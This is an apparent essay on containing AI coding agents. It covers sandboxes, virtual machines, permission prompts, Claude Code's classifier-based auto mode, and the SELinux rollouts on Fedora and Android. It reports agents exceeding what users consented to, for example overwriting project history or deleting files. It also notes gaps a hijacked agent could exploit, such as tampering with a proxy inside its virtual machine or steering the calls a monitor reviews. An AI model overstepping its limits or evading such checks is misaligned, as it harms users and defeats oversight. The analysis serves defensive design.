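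Limits on an agent can hold even if it takes full administrator control inside its virtual machine, provided that something outside the machine enforces them. According to Anthropic, two of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms are enforced from outside. The virtual machine's own kernel enforces the other four, which Anthropic deliberately kept minimal.

This layer fails mostly because of what people let through it. Sharing a project folder also shares any key saved in it. A link inside a shared folder can point outside it, so the software must check where the link leads before deciding whether to allow access. The layer's limits don't apply to extensions that run on the host.

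Anthropic has found that the long-established components, namely hypervisors, gVisor and the Linux system-call filter, have been the most dependable across its products. In its most consequential incident, a network proxy it had written itself failed. When comparing two enclosures, it therefore helps to know which components are new, because a virtual machine with a custom network filter may leak more than a plain sandbox with no network access.

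### Applying Anderson's three tests

| Layer | Is every access checked? | Can the agent tamper with the check? | Can people verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No; the model may simply comply | Yes; hostile text enters the same input as the rules | No |
| Harness | Only on the routes that its maker covered | Sometimes, if its settings and records are files that the agent can write | Partly; people can read fixed rules, but can't verify a model acting as judge |
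| Operating-system sandbox | Yes for processes inside it; no for outside services that act for them | Only through a kernel flaw, or through a process outside that can lift the sandbox | The policy, yes; the kernel is far too large |
| Virtual machine | Yes for what crosses its edge; no for what happens within | Only through a hypervisor flaw, for the limits enforced outside | The list of shared folders, yes; the hypervisor, hardly, for an outsider |

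Li and colleagues are more generous to sandboxes, which they rate as passing all three tests. Their third test is whether someone can check the policy in advance. Anderson wanted people to be able to analyse the whole mechanism, and the Windows, macOS and Linux kernels all fail that standard because each has millions of lines of code. Li and colleagues cite seL4, a small kernel that researchers have proved correct, as evidence that the standard is achievable, but ordinary laptops don't run it.

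*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out another advantage of written policies. If the enforcement is correct, removing a permission never reopens something that an earlier version of the policy had closed, whereas a new round of training doesn't guarantee this.

The paper also responds to the objection that a sufficiently capable model will escape any enclosure. It argues that containment in the OpenAI incident was incomplete, and that known principles explain each gap. This is only partly reassuring, because explaining a gap afterwards is easier than finding every gap beforehand, and the paper concedes that complete containment is hard to build when it depends on large, general-purpose services. But the objection isn't a reason to rely on the model's good behaviour instead, since the model is what has to be contained.

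### Why the lowest layer cannot decide everything

Not every limit belongs at the bottom layer, even though that layer does best on these tests, because an operating system can't distinguish an upload the user wants from a theft. When a programmer asks an agent to publish a website, a process reads the cloud credentials, connects to the cloud provider and sends data. An attacker with an account at the same provider could steal files by having the agent do the same things.

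*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this the semantic gap. People state policies in terms of purposes, but the system enforces them on files, commands and addresses. Browsers deal with this by dividing the work. The operating system decides which folders a browser may write to, and the browser, which has the necessary context, decides which cookies go to which website. Agents have no settled middle layer like the browser, and turn vague requests directly into low-level commands.

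Claude Cowork's leak through an approved domain fell into this gap. The only thing wrong with the upload was that it used someone else's key, and Anthropic's servers couldn't distinguish the request from any other customer's. Anthropic therefore put the new check in a proxy inside the virtual machine, the only place where software could detect that the key hadn't come from the user's session. This position is presumably weaker than one outside the machine, because an agent that took control of the machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

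Strong isolation also makes a theft harder to notice, because a company's security software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Logs collected afterwards may not reveal the theft either, because an agent that follows hostile instructions from a tool leaves a record of a successful, authorised call.

An agent can cause harm even when no single step is wrong. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, so the second request makes the key public. The user wanted both steps, and Adam and colleagues saw Claude 4.5 Haiku carry them out. A fixed policy for the whole machine can prevent this only with a blanket restriction, such as a sandbox without network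 access, which they say users "are sure to disable quickly". They didn't measure this, but programmers are unlikely to keep a rule that stops them from publishing any code.

Their alternative is a policy that changes with each call. A program first analyses a tool's code and lists the effects the tool can have, such as writing files or using the network. The tool's developer wraps each effect in its own small sandbox, and the same analysis verifies that none is missing. When the model requests the tool, software on the user's side either blocks the call or sends limits that apply only to that call. This would let an agent publish one project but not another. But the design requires someone to have already supplied the right policy and every tool developer to cooperate, and the prototype covered only one real tool server.

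Another approach is information flow control, in which the system would label the contents of the credentials file as secret, pass that label on to anything derived from them, and refuse to send labelled data to an outside address. This could catch the copied configuration file, even though each step was allowed. But when data passes through a language model, it is hard to tell what an output derives from. The safe assumption is that it derives from everything in the model's input, so before long everything carries every label and the agent can't send anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an open research problem. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) starts from network security and arrives at a similar division, in which fixed mechanisms enforce the limits and context-aware policies make the finer decisions.

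### Matching the limit to the layer

The best layer for enforcing a limit depends mostly on which facts the limit relies on. Some limits are easy to write in advance as a path or an address. For example, an agent for editing documents never needs to open the folder of cloud credentials. Those limits belong in the operating system or a virtual machine, where a persuasive email or a careless paste can't change them. Other limits depend on the task. The harness has to work those out because it has the user's request, but it can hand the result to the operating system to enforce, as Microsoft Execution Containers allow. Training makes an agent less likely to run into any of these limits, and it is often the only protection against harmful actions the limits allow, such as sending the wrong file to the right address.

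An agent that needs the credentials is harder to limit, because every layer has to let it use them. A designer can still reduce what there is to steal, as Anthropic does by giving Cowork's virtual machine only a limited session token. An attacker could still steal the token, but it would be much less useful than the programmer's permanent keys.

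## Deciding between asking the user and setting a fixed limit

When an agent is about to do something risky, its harness can stop and ask a person, or a fixed limit can block the action no matter who wants it. Asking is more flexible, because a person can approve an upload that a rule would have blocked. But it only works if that person reads the question and knows enough to answer it. Microsoft tried asking on millions of computers with Windows Vista, released to consumers in January 2007, and published figures on the results in October 2008.

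### How Windows Vista asked

Most people used earlier versions of Windows as administrators, so every program they started could change anything on the machine. In 2008, 75% of machines still had a single account with full administrator rights, according to *User Account Control* by Fathi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of the core of Windows. Developers had come to depend on those rights, often without noticing, for example by saving a program's settings in a place meant for the system. Windows XP itself required administrator rights to view the time zone in its control panel.

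User Account Control gave programs fewer rights by default and let the user raise them case by case:

1. When an administrator logs in, Windows creates two access tokens, which are records of what a program running for that person may do. One carries ordinary rights and the other carries full administrator rights.
2. Every program the user starts gets the ordinary token.
3. If a program needs more, for example to install software, Windows switches to the secure desktop, which shows a single dialog over a dimmed picture of the screen. The system owns this desktop, so an ordinary program can't draw a false publisher's name over the dialog.
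4. If the user agrees, the program runs with the full token. Someone without administrator rights has to enter the password of an account that has them.

Windows also let many older programs work without a prompt by redirecting their writes from system locations to private copies.

Microsoft originally meant the dialog to be a barrier against malware, as it appeared to be. In *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, Russinovich explains that the company gave up on making it a security boundary because of usability and compatibility. If an installer had no digital signature, the dialog showed only its file name, so malware already running in the account could swap in a hostile installer with the same name and wait for the user to approve it. Malware could also use ordinary rights to steal or delete all the user's files without triggering a prompt. According to Russinovich, the prompt was mainly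 for convenience. If people had needed to switch accounts to install software, most would have switched to the administrator account and stayed there, and developers would have had no reason to change their programs.

### What happened to the users and to the software

The prompts worked badly as a check by users. On home computers, administrators approved 89% of them in the original Vista and 91% after its first service pack, a large update. In one of Microsoft's lab studies, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a dialog, and some didn't remember seeing one. Fathi worried that people were approving out of habit because there were so many prompts.

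The lab result is better evidence of this than the approval rate, because most programs that ask for administrator rights are legitimate and even a careful user would approve most requests. But someone who can't say why a dialog appeared can hardly have weighed the request. Better wording helped, since 83% of participants could explain the redesigned dialogs Microsoft tested for Windows 7. Explaining a dialog is still easier than recognising that a hostile program triggered it.

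The software changed much more. The number of different programs and tasks that produced prompts fell 78%, from 775,312 in Vista's first months to 168,149 by August 2008. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%. A session runs from login to logoff, up to a day.

It is unclear whether the prompts caused this, because Microsoft had no comparison group of Vista users without User Account Control, and other things could have lowered the numbers. Fathi points out that people install programs and change settings mostly when a computer is new. The service pack also removed some of Windows's own prompts. The figures came from customers who had volunteered to send data, and anyone who turned the feature off stopped producing prompts. Windows components rose from 17 to 29 of the 50 most frequent sources of prompts, which Fathi attributes to outside developers fixing their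 programs, but the same shift could have happened if people had installed fewer programs.

Still, the prompts probably caused some of the fall, though these data can't show how much. A developer whose program interrupted customers every day had a strong reason to fix it, and Russinovich says the changes were generally minor. Developers also couldn't easily get around the prompt. Users had been asking since the Vista beta for a way to exempt programs they trusted, but Microsoft refused because a program's installer could have added the program to the list of exemptions.

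Behind the visible prompt, the system limited every program to ordinary rights, whether or not anyone read the dialog. Developers had to adapt to this limit, and the prompt made it tolerable while they did.

### How Android changed the moment of asking

Early versions of Android asked for permission once, before installation, by showing the user a list of everything the app could access, such as contacts or location. The user could accept the whole list or not install the app. In 2012, Felt, Ha and colleagues tested in *Android Permissions* whether users paid attention to the list, understood it and acted on it. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched others install apps in a laboratory. According to a presentation by one of the researchers, Egelman (2012), 17.5% of survey respondents said they looked at permissions, and 17% of laboratory participants did so. Another 42% of the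 laboratory participants did not know that permissions existed. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, since people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys.

Since 2015, Android apps have had to ask for the more sensitive permissions, such as camera access, when they need them, and users can refuse and still keep the app. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) examined this model with 1,719 people in ten countries and regions. For 30 days, participants ran a research app on their phones that sampled their permission decisions and asked for their reasons. They were more likely to refuse a request they hadn't expected.

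The new timing helped users judge whether a request made sense. Someone who has just pressed a camera button knows why an app wants the camera, while someone who has opened a torch app has good reason to wonder. But the timing didn't teach users what each permission covers. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* drew on the settings of 4,636 Android users and surveys of 1,559 people, and found several common misunderstandings under the newer model too.

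Asking the user is practical on Android because the system asks about so little. It blocks each app from other apps' private files without asking, and it usually asks about a sensitive permission once per app rather than at every use. A coding agent's prompts are harder for the user to judge because the agent, not the user, chooses each step, and it may choose hundreds in an afternoon.

### What Claude Code's approval rate can't show

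Anthropic's usage data at first showed that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Both are higher than the rates that worried Microsoft.

An approval rate can't show whether people are careless. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. Reviewers who catch every harmful request and reviewers who catch none could both approve 97%, because nearly all the requests they refuse would be harmless. To tell them apart, someone has to know which requests were harmful. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore recommends planting incorrect proposals that can do no damage and checking whether reviewers notice, as well as recording how long they take to answer.

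Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, where they had nothing to lose if a disk was wiped, so programmers guarding their own files would probably refuse more often. But this doesn't explain the decline, because the environment was equally disposable throughout the session.

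People can do much better than this when the questions are few and clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven. They had advantages that a programmer lacks after approving sixty harmless commands in an afternoon: each prompt described the action in everyday language, the whole session took about eleven minutes, and more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal.

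Yan also tested letting users write their own rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. This group blocked only about 40% of excessive actions, fewer than the people who decided on each action individually. The comparison is imperfect because Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended. Still, the result suggests that if a maker offers "ask" as a choice, most users will choose it, and any firm limit will have to come from someone else.

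Sometimes even an attentive reader can't find the answer in the prompt. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a common pair of commands that clears out old build files and compiles a program again. In one project it deletes only files that the compiler can recreate, while in another it deletes the source code and its history, because each project has its own file defining what "clean" means. The text of the command is identical. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. (Some cases involved both.)

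Programmers rate their own attention more highly. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Among those who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. More than three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These habits may well help, but few of Anthropic's testers caught a command chosen to be obviously dangerous.

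### Do experienced users supervise in another way?

A high approval rate would matter less if people were watching the agent's work and stopping it when it went wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some evidence of this. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from checking each step to intervening when needed. *SWE-chat* (2026), which collected real sessions, also shows that users aren't passive. They interrupted Claude Code in only 3.5–5.2% of turns, but objected to what it had done after roughly 46% of prompts.

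Most of these interruptions, though, are just users directing the work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reproduces Anthropic's list of reasons for interrupting. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. These users were probably more concerned about the quality of their code than about damage to their files.

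An interruption also comes after the agent has started, when a bad edit can still be undone but a leaked key can't be made secret again. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls through its API, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model made the estimate from individual calls, so it could easily have missed harm that builds up over several steps. Still, if the figure is roughly right, supervision after the fact is good enough for the great majority of actions, but about 8,000 calls in that sample would need another safeguard.

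### Letting a classifier approve

Anthropic has mainly addressed this with auto mode, which uses a classifier to review Claude Code's actions. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that for most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages because they may contain hostile instructions. However, an attacker who steers the agent can still shape the tool calls that the classifier reviews.

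The review has two stages. A quick pass errs on the side of blocking and stops 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower pass rechecks the flagged actions, which lowers that rate to 0.4%. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

The classifier caught 83% of overeager actions, but that figure comes from only 52 real cases, nine of which it missed. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 70% to 91%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) is not permission to overwrite the project's history.

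The later, larger test compares auto mode directly with human testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its 1,053 testers. Of the 116 it let through, the testers had caught six, so having a tired person check whatever the classifier approves would have added very little. Anthropic also reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker because users choose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may prefer to approve by hand.

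Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026 and the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by mid-November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Cursor has made a similar change. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak), the company reports that its classifier, now the default for new users, blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. The classifier can open a script before deciding whether the agent may run it.

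A classifier reviews commands better than a distracted person does, but it isn't a fixed limit. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Harm hidden inside a tool is especially hard to catch. Wu and colleagues gave agents harmless-looking requests to run tools that secretly destroyed files. With six existing systems, including auto mode with another company's model as its classifier, between 35% and 94% of the tasks ended in harm.

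Their own system runs each command in a container without network access, records what the command did, and then asks a model whether to keep the result. If the answer is no, the system restores the earlier state. This cut harmful outcomes to 7.8% and wrongly blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks with harmless tools. It works because the system can undo whatever happens inside the container, but it couldn't undo sending an email.

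### A rule for when to ask

A harness maker should ask the user only about actions that are rare, hard to undo, and clear to that particular user from what the dialog shows.

Frequent questions tire the reviewer, so the maker should first remove the need for most of them. Claude Code's sandbox did this when it cut prompts by 84%. Anthropic's testers were catching very little after 50 prompts, though there is no exact number that people can handle. People seem to pay more attention when they are asked about a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans must have been turned down because of the approach, not safety, but users had at least read them.

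If an action is easy to undo, the agent can take it without asking first and show the user the change afterwards. For example, it can edit a file under version control, which keeps earlier versions. The agent's maker has to prevent it from deleting them.

Whether a user can judge an action depends on what the user knows and how the dialog describes the action. An office worker can decide whether an email should go to a customer, but not whether a shell command is safe. A programmer often can, unless the command's effects depend on a script that the dialog doesn't show. If a clearer description would solve the problem, the maker should write one. Otherwise, the maker should set a fixed limit or leave the decision to someone with the necessary knowledge, such as an administrator.

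Actions that are both frequent and irreversible also call for a fixed limit, with a classifier to review what the limit still allows. Vista's history suggests that a fixed limit can also push agents to work with less access. When a sandbox blocks a command, the agent has to find a way to do the job with less access, much as developers did when Windows stopped giving their programs administrator rights. Prompts don't create the same pressure, because a harness maker can get rid of annoying ones by asking less often, which leaves the agent's access as wide as before.

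Some things should be off-limits to an agent even if it would rarely need to ask for them and the user is an expert. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a confirmation prompt before the upload would have gone to the person the attacker had already fooled.

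## Introducing a mandatory limit without driving people to switch it off

People tend to switch off a mandatory limit when it stops their ordinary work, and then it does nothing. Two vendors introduced the same limit, SELinux, in different ways. SELinux is the mandatory access control system that the US National Security Agency (NSA) released for Linux in 2000. Fedora, a free Linux distribution backed by the company Red Hat, tried to confine the whole system in 2004 and had to back off. Google first shipped SELinux on Android in 2013 without letting it block anything, and two releases later enforced its rules on every process.

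### How SELinux labels and rules work

SELinux attaches a label to every process and to everything a process might use, such as a file or a network port. The part of the label that matters here is called the type, and the type of a process is also called its domain. The policy is a long list of rules, each of which allows one domain to do certain things to one type. When the system starts Apache, a widely used web server, SELinux puts the new process in a domain called httpd_t. If Apache then tries to open a web page:

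1. The kernel applies the ordinary Linux permissions. If they forbid the access, it fails.
2. If they allow it, SELinux looks up the labels of the process and the file.
3. If a rule lets httpd_t read files of that type, the file opens. If there is no such rule, SELinux denies the access.

SELinux can therefore only take access away. It also applies to processes that run as root, the all-powerful administrator account.

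The Android Open Source Project defines two SELinux modes: permissive, which logs violations but allows them, and enforcing, which logs and blocks them. A vendor can also make a single domain permissive while the rest of the system enforces the rules. Fedora's developers did not have that option in 2004, since *Have You Driven an SELinux Lately* (Morris, 2008) still described it as under development.

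### Fedora's two attempts

Fedora turned on SELinux in a test version of Fedora Core 2 in early 2004, with a "strict" policy that covered everything, including users' own sessions. Programs failed unexpectedly. Some failures exposed real programming errors, according to Morris, but people generally thought the policy was too strict. Walters (2004), in *please try SELinux again*, reported that a high percentage of Fedora's own developers, the people best able to fix the policy, had disabled it. This was an impression from talking to colleagues at Red Hat, not a count.

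*Fedora Core 2 and SELinux* (Nottingham, 2004) announced in April that the finished release would include SELinux but leave it off, because turning it on could damage the aims of both projects. Ten days later, Pete Chown warned on a mailing list that people whose work SELinux disrupted would turn it off and were unlikely to try it again, even if others told them it had improved. Smalley (2004), who worked on SELinux at the NSA, replied by asking what people would think of a relaxed policy that confined only a few network services.

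Fedora Core 3 shipped that November with SELinux on and a "targeted" policy of this kind. It confined nine background services, among them the web server, the name server and the program that sets the clock. Even nine took a lot of work. *Inside SELinux on Fedora Core 3* (Edge, 2004) describes the rules for the clock program, which had separate entries for its data file, its network port, its source of random numbers and much else. Fedora had reduced the number of programs it confined, but it kept fail-safe defaults for these nine, so SELinux still denied them anything the rules didn't allow.

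Chown's warning was partly right. Anyone who had disabled SELinux before upgrading would not be running the new policy, so Walters had to ask developers to undo their old settings by hand. A vendor that ships a bad first release can lose its testers for the second.

### The argument over the web server

The targeted policy still caused trouble with Apache, whose ordinary use varies a great deal between machines. *SELinux should be off by default in FC3* (Grennan, 2004) quotes Arjan van de Ven, a Red Hat developer, as saying that the default policy should be "invisible unless you're an exploit". It was not invisible to Apache users, because a script that generates web pages needed one label, data the script could read another, and data it could change a third. SELinux could not guess which files the owner wanted a script to change.

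Smalley thought teaching people to relabel files was no great burden, since they already had to set ordinary permissions. Adams, who worked for a web-hosting company, replied that its customers uploaded their files by FTP, which has a command for setting permissions but none for setting labels. Orton, another Red Hat developer, objected that people now had to understand SELinux to do normal things with Apache. Even Apache's command for testing its configuration, which should have printed "OK", printed nothing. Orton later called the policy an "invisible tripwire" for new administrators and predicted that they would throw away Fedora's version of Apache and build their own.

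Walters conceded that Orton was right about the extra knowledge, but thought people would have to learn new things if Linux security was to improve. He pointed out that an administrator could turn off enforcement for Apache alone. He also said that the existing policy prevented a compromised script from deleting the entire website, and that a looser policy would remove this protection. Van de Ven wanted a default that left working practices alone, even if it allowed a bit more than a security specialist would like.

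Fedora followed van de Ven's approach. Walsh (2004), in *unified_type patch for apache*, proposed a setting that treated all web content alike, to be on in the targeted policy and off in the strict one. When a user complained that this allowed too much, Walters (2004), in *SELinux/httpd integration*, defended it, arguing that more people might turn off enforcement for Apache altogether if everyone who ran a simple website had to learn relabelling. He suggested that Fedora could tighten the setting once people had more experience. A draft guide to Fedora 11 from March 2009 describes the setting as off by default, so Fedora seems to have tightened it eventually.

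The loosened policy still kept Apache away from the rest of the machine, which was most of what the limit was for.

Later figures, though hard to interpret, suggest that most people left SELinux on. In February 2008, Morris (2008), in *SELinux smolt stats*, reported that it was enabled on 94% of the Fedora 8 machines that sent data to the project. He cautioned that it was unclear what the numbers meant, partly because "enabled" includes permissive mode. Two years later, Sundaram (2010), in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*, cited 68.9% from the same incomplete survey, in reply to a developer who knew nobody who used SELinux. By April 2008, Morris counted policy rules for several hundred applications, far more than the earlier nine services, but ordinary users' sessions were still unconfined.

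### How Android introduced the same mechanism

Android 4.3, released in July 2013, included SELinux in permissive mode, which logs violations without blocking them. Android 4.4 followed in October and enforced the rules on four services: one that sets up storage for new apps, one that manages the network, one that mounts storage, and the process from which every app starts. Smalley and Craig, in *Security Enhanced (SE) Android* (2013), had explained that privileged services like these mattered most because, without SELinux, a flaw in any one of them would compromise the security of the whole phone. Android 5.0 then extended enforcement to all domains, of which there were more than 60.

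At first, enforcing mode came with loose rules. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (Im, Chen and Wallach, 2018) examines some 16,000 changes to the policy and measures how much it allowed by counting the smallest possible permissions, such as one domain's right to read one type of file. In 2013, a Google engineer raised that count from 214,000 to 2,315,000 with a single change, which put every domain in an "unconfined" group that could do almost anything. The engineer wrote that this would prevent denials and that Google would tighten the rules over time. The tightening took about a year and a half, and the unconfined group was no longer in use by Android 6.0.

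*Security Enhancements (SE) for Android* (Smalley, 2014) describes a rollout that was partly complete. In Android 4.4.2 on Google's Nexus 5 phone, 4 of 48 domains were both confined and enforcing, compared with 43 of 61 in the code for the next release. For domains with unfinished rules, test versions of Android logged violations so that developers could fix them, while customers' phones enforced a much looser set of rules. Even the looser rules blocked a few things that no ordinary service needs, such as reading the phone's raw memory.

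### Why it held on phones

Im and colleagues found that Google's engineers wrote the vast majority of the policy changes and all the important ones. App developers didn't have to write any rules, because Android put all ordinary third-party apps in one shared domain. Smalley and Craig had designed the policy to be invisible to users and developers unless an app broke one of its security goals. The policy could be small because Android's separate user accounts already kept apps apart. Their first version had 1,251 rules that granted access, compared with 96,010 in Fedora's policy at the time.

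Phone makers could have undone this by shipping their devices in permissive mode. The Android Open Source Project's *9.7. Kernel Security Features*, part of the requirements for compatible devices, forbids it. The Android 8.1 version requires enforcing mode for every domain and prohibits makers from letting users or app developers configure SELinux. Makers may add rules for their own hardware, but they can't remove Google's list of accesses that no rule may grant. By 2014, Google had added automated tests for some of these requirements.

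Under the same requirements, makers must keep existing apps working. A phone that enforced a policy but broke its owner's apps would fail the requirements, just as a phone in permissive mode would.

It is hard to say how much each of these causes contributed. Android's users had no supported way to turn SELinux off, so leaving it on doesn't show that they were content with it. App developers could have complained as loudly as Fedora's did, but they had much less reason to, since the limit rarely affected them.

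### What does not carry over to desktops

Google knew in advance nearly every program its policy had to confine, because the services came with the phone. A desktop vendor doesn't know which compilers, scripts and servers its customers will run or where they will keep their files, which is why Apache caused trouble. A coding agent is more like Apache than like the service that mounts a phone's storage, because its needs change with each project.

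Desktop programs share files and a screen in ways that Android apps mostly don't. Morris called extending SELinux to the desktop a significant undertaking, because developers would have to analyse every layer and add checks to each. A vendor can forbid phone makers to offer an off switch, but the owner of a desktop is often its administrator, and a Linux distributor can't stop owners from changing a system they control.

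Android's policy started small, but Im and colleagues found its complexity growing exponentially and warned that people would eventually be unable to understand it. A vendor that writes all the rules so that nobody else has to must also maintain them indefinitely.

### How small error rates interrupt many tasks

A policy can be right about almost every access and still be unbearable. Suppose that a task makes *n* accesses, all of them legitimate, and that the policy wrongly blocks each one with probability *p*. The chance that one access goes through is 1 − *p*. If the accesses are independent, the chance that all of them go through is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the share of tasks with at least one wrongful block is

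1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Accesses that the policy covers | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 18.1% | 86.6% |

A policy that wrongly blocks one access in 1,000 would interrupt about 18% of tasks that require 200 accesses. A programmer who gives an agent ten such tasks a day would be interrupted on about 86% of days. To interrupt only one task in twenty, the policy could wrongly block at most about one access in 3,900.

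Wrongful blocks cluster rather than occurring independently, because a missing rule blocks the same access every time. If a project keeps its build files in an unusual folder, every task in that project may fail while other projects run normally. For the same average error rate, clustering reduces the share of tasks interrupted, but it also concentrates the interruptions on a few people, who then have a strong reason to turn the sandbox off. A maker should therefore look at the worst-affected projects as well as the average.

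Such clustering may occur with Cursor's classifier, which blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews but interrupts only about 7% of chats. If blocks were independent and each one interrupted the user, the average chat would contain fewer than two reviewed actions. Some chats may be that short, but it is also likely that blocks cluster or that the agent often finds another way to proceed. The formula omits this last possibility because it counts every block as an interruption.

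### Steps for an agent sandbox

A maker needs a log to estimate *n* and *p* for its own users, so logging is a sensible first step. In permissive mode, the sandbox would compare each of the agent's actions with a draft policy and record what it would have blocked. An ordinary activity log shows what the agent did but not which actions would have broken a rule, so a buyer who wants to test a policy before enforcing it should ask the maker specifically about permissive mode. If a product doesn't have one, a tester can run the agent in an enforcing sandbox on copies of real projects and count the failures, although an early block may hide later ones.

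Permissive mode only reports violations and protects nobody, so the maker has to keep its prompts or classifier running while that mode is on. The maker should also set a date for permissive mode to end. Lee (2004), in *Core 3 Release 1*, asked Fedora to ship SELinux in report-only mode and let users turn on enforcement themselves. That would have left the protection optional, and most users would probably never have turned it on. Android's fully permissive stage lasted one release.

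The maker can then enforce the limit on the riskiest kind of access. If that covers only 10 of a task's 200 accesses, a 1% error rate interrupts fewer than 10% of tasks, compared with 87% if the policy covers them all. For a coding agent, network connections from shell commands are a good place to start. An attacker needs such a connection to send stolen keys out directly, and most projects probably connect to only a few addresses, such as the sites they download packages from. The maker can block everything else, as Fedora kept strict rules for its nine services. Limits on writing and reading files can follow.

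Repairs should come before each extension of the limit, starting with the most common failures. If one missing rule causes half of the wrongful blocks, adding it cuts the interrupted share in the 18% example to about 9.5%. Each repair should be narrow. Smalley describes a phone service that needed direct access to the storage chip, which the policy forbade. The fix gave two sections of the chip their own label and let the service use only those. Similarly, an agent whose compiler needs a cache folder should get access to that folder, not the whole home directory.

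A maker shouldn't turn log entries into permissions automatically. Linux has a tool that does this, and Smalley warns developers not to add its suggestions blindly, though Im and colleagues call the practice common. It is more dangerous with an agent because some logged violations may be an attacker's attempts. A person has to check what the agent was trying to do. Some violations need no rule because the program works without the access.

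Once the remaining error rate is tolerable, the maker can enforce the limit for everyone and put only new or changed rules through permissive mode. The maker should also explain each block. Android's requirements forbid a visible message when SELinux stops a violation, which makes sense if only misbehaving apps cause violations, but an agent will sometimes hit the limit while doing what its user asked. Fedora's administrators had to know to look in a separate system log until October 2006, two years after Orton's complaint, when a tool arrived that alerted them and suggested a remedy. An agent's sandbox should immediately report what access it blocked and under which rule, so that the agent can try a permitted route and the user can tell a policy error from a bug in the project.

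## Designing exceptions and off switches

Even a well-tested limit sometimes blocks legitimate work, so its maker has to decide how people can get past it. Makers often fear that most users will turn the limit off. In the March 2008 issue of *Maximum PC*, the editor wrote that most users turned off Windows Vista's User Account Control prompts "after mere moments". In response, Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) reported that User Account Control was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%. The data came from 9 million sessions in late 2007 and excluded Microsoft's own computers and unfinished versions of Vista.

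Those figures count sessions rather than people, and the rise doesn't show that anyone turned the prompts back on, since later buyers may just have been less inclined to change settings. But the magazine could be right only if almost everyone who turned the prompts off was missing from Microsoft's data. SELinux also stayed on in most of the machines in the Fedora project's incomplete surveys.

A maker should still plan for the minority of users who turn a protection off. About one Vista session in eight ran without User Account Control, and users annoyed by its prompts had to either keep them all or turn them all off.

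### Five choices

Anyone who designs an exception has to settle five things:

- **Who may make it.** This could be the user, an administrator, the vendor or, if the design is careless, the program under restriction.
- **How much it covers.** It could be one action, one program or the whole machine.
- **How long it lasts.** It could end with the task, on a set date or never.
- **How hard it is to make.** It could take a click, a password or a restart.
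- **Whether the system records it.** Without a record, nobody can review old exceptions or investigate one that an attacker used.

Vista's off switch covered the whole machine and lasted until someone reversed it. A user bothered by only one badly written program still had to give up protection for all the others.

### Automatic elevation in Windows 7

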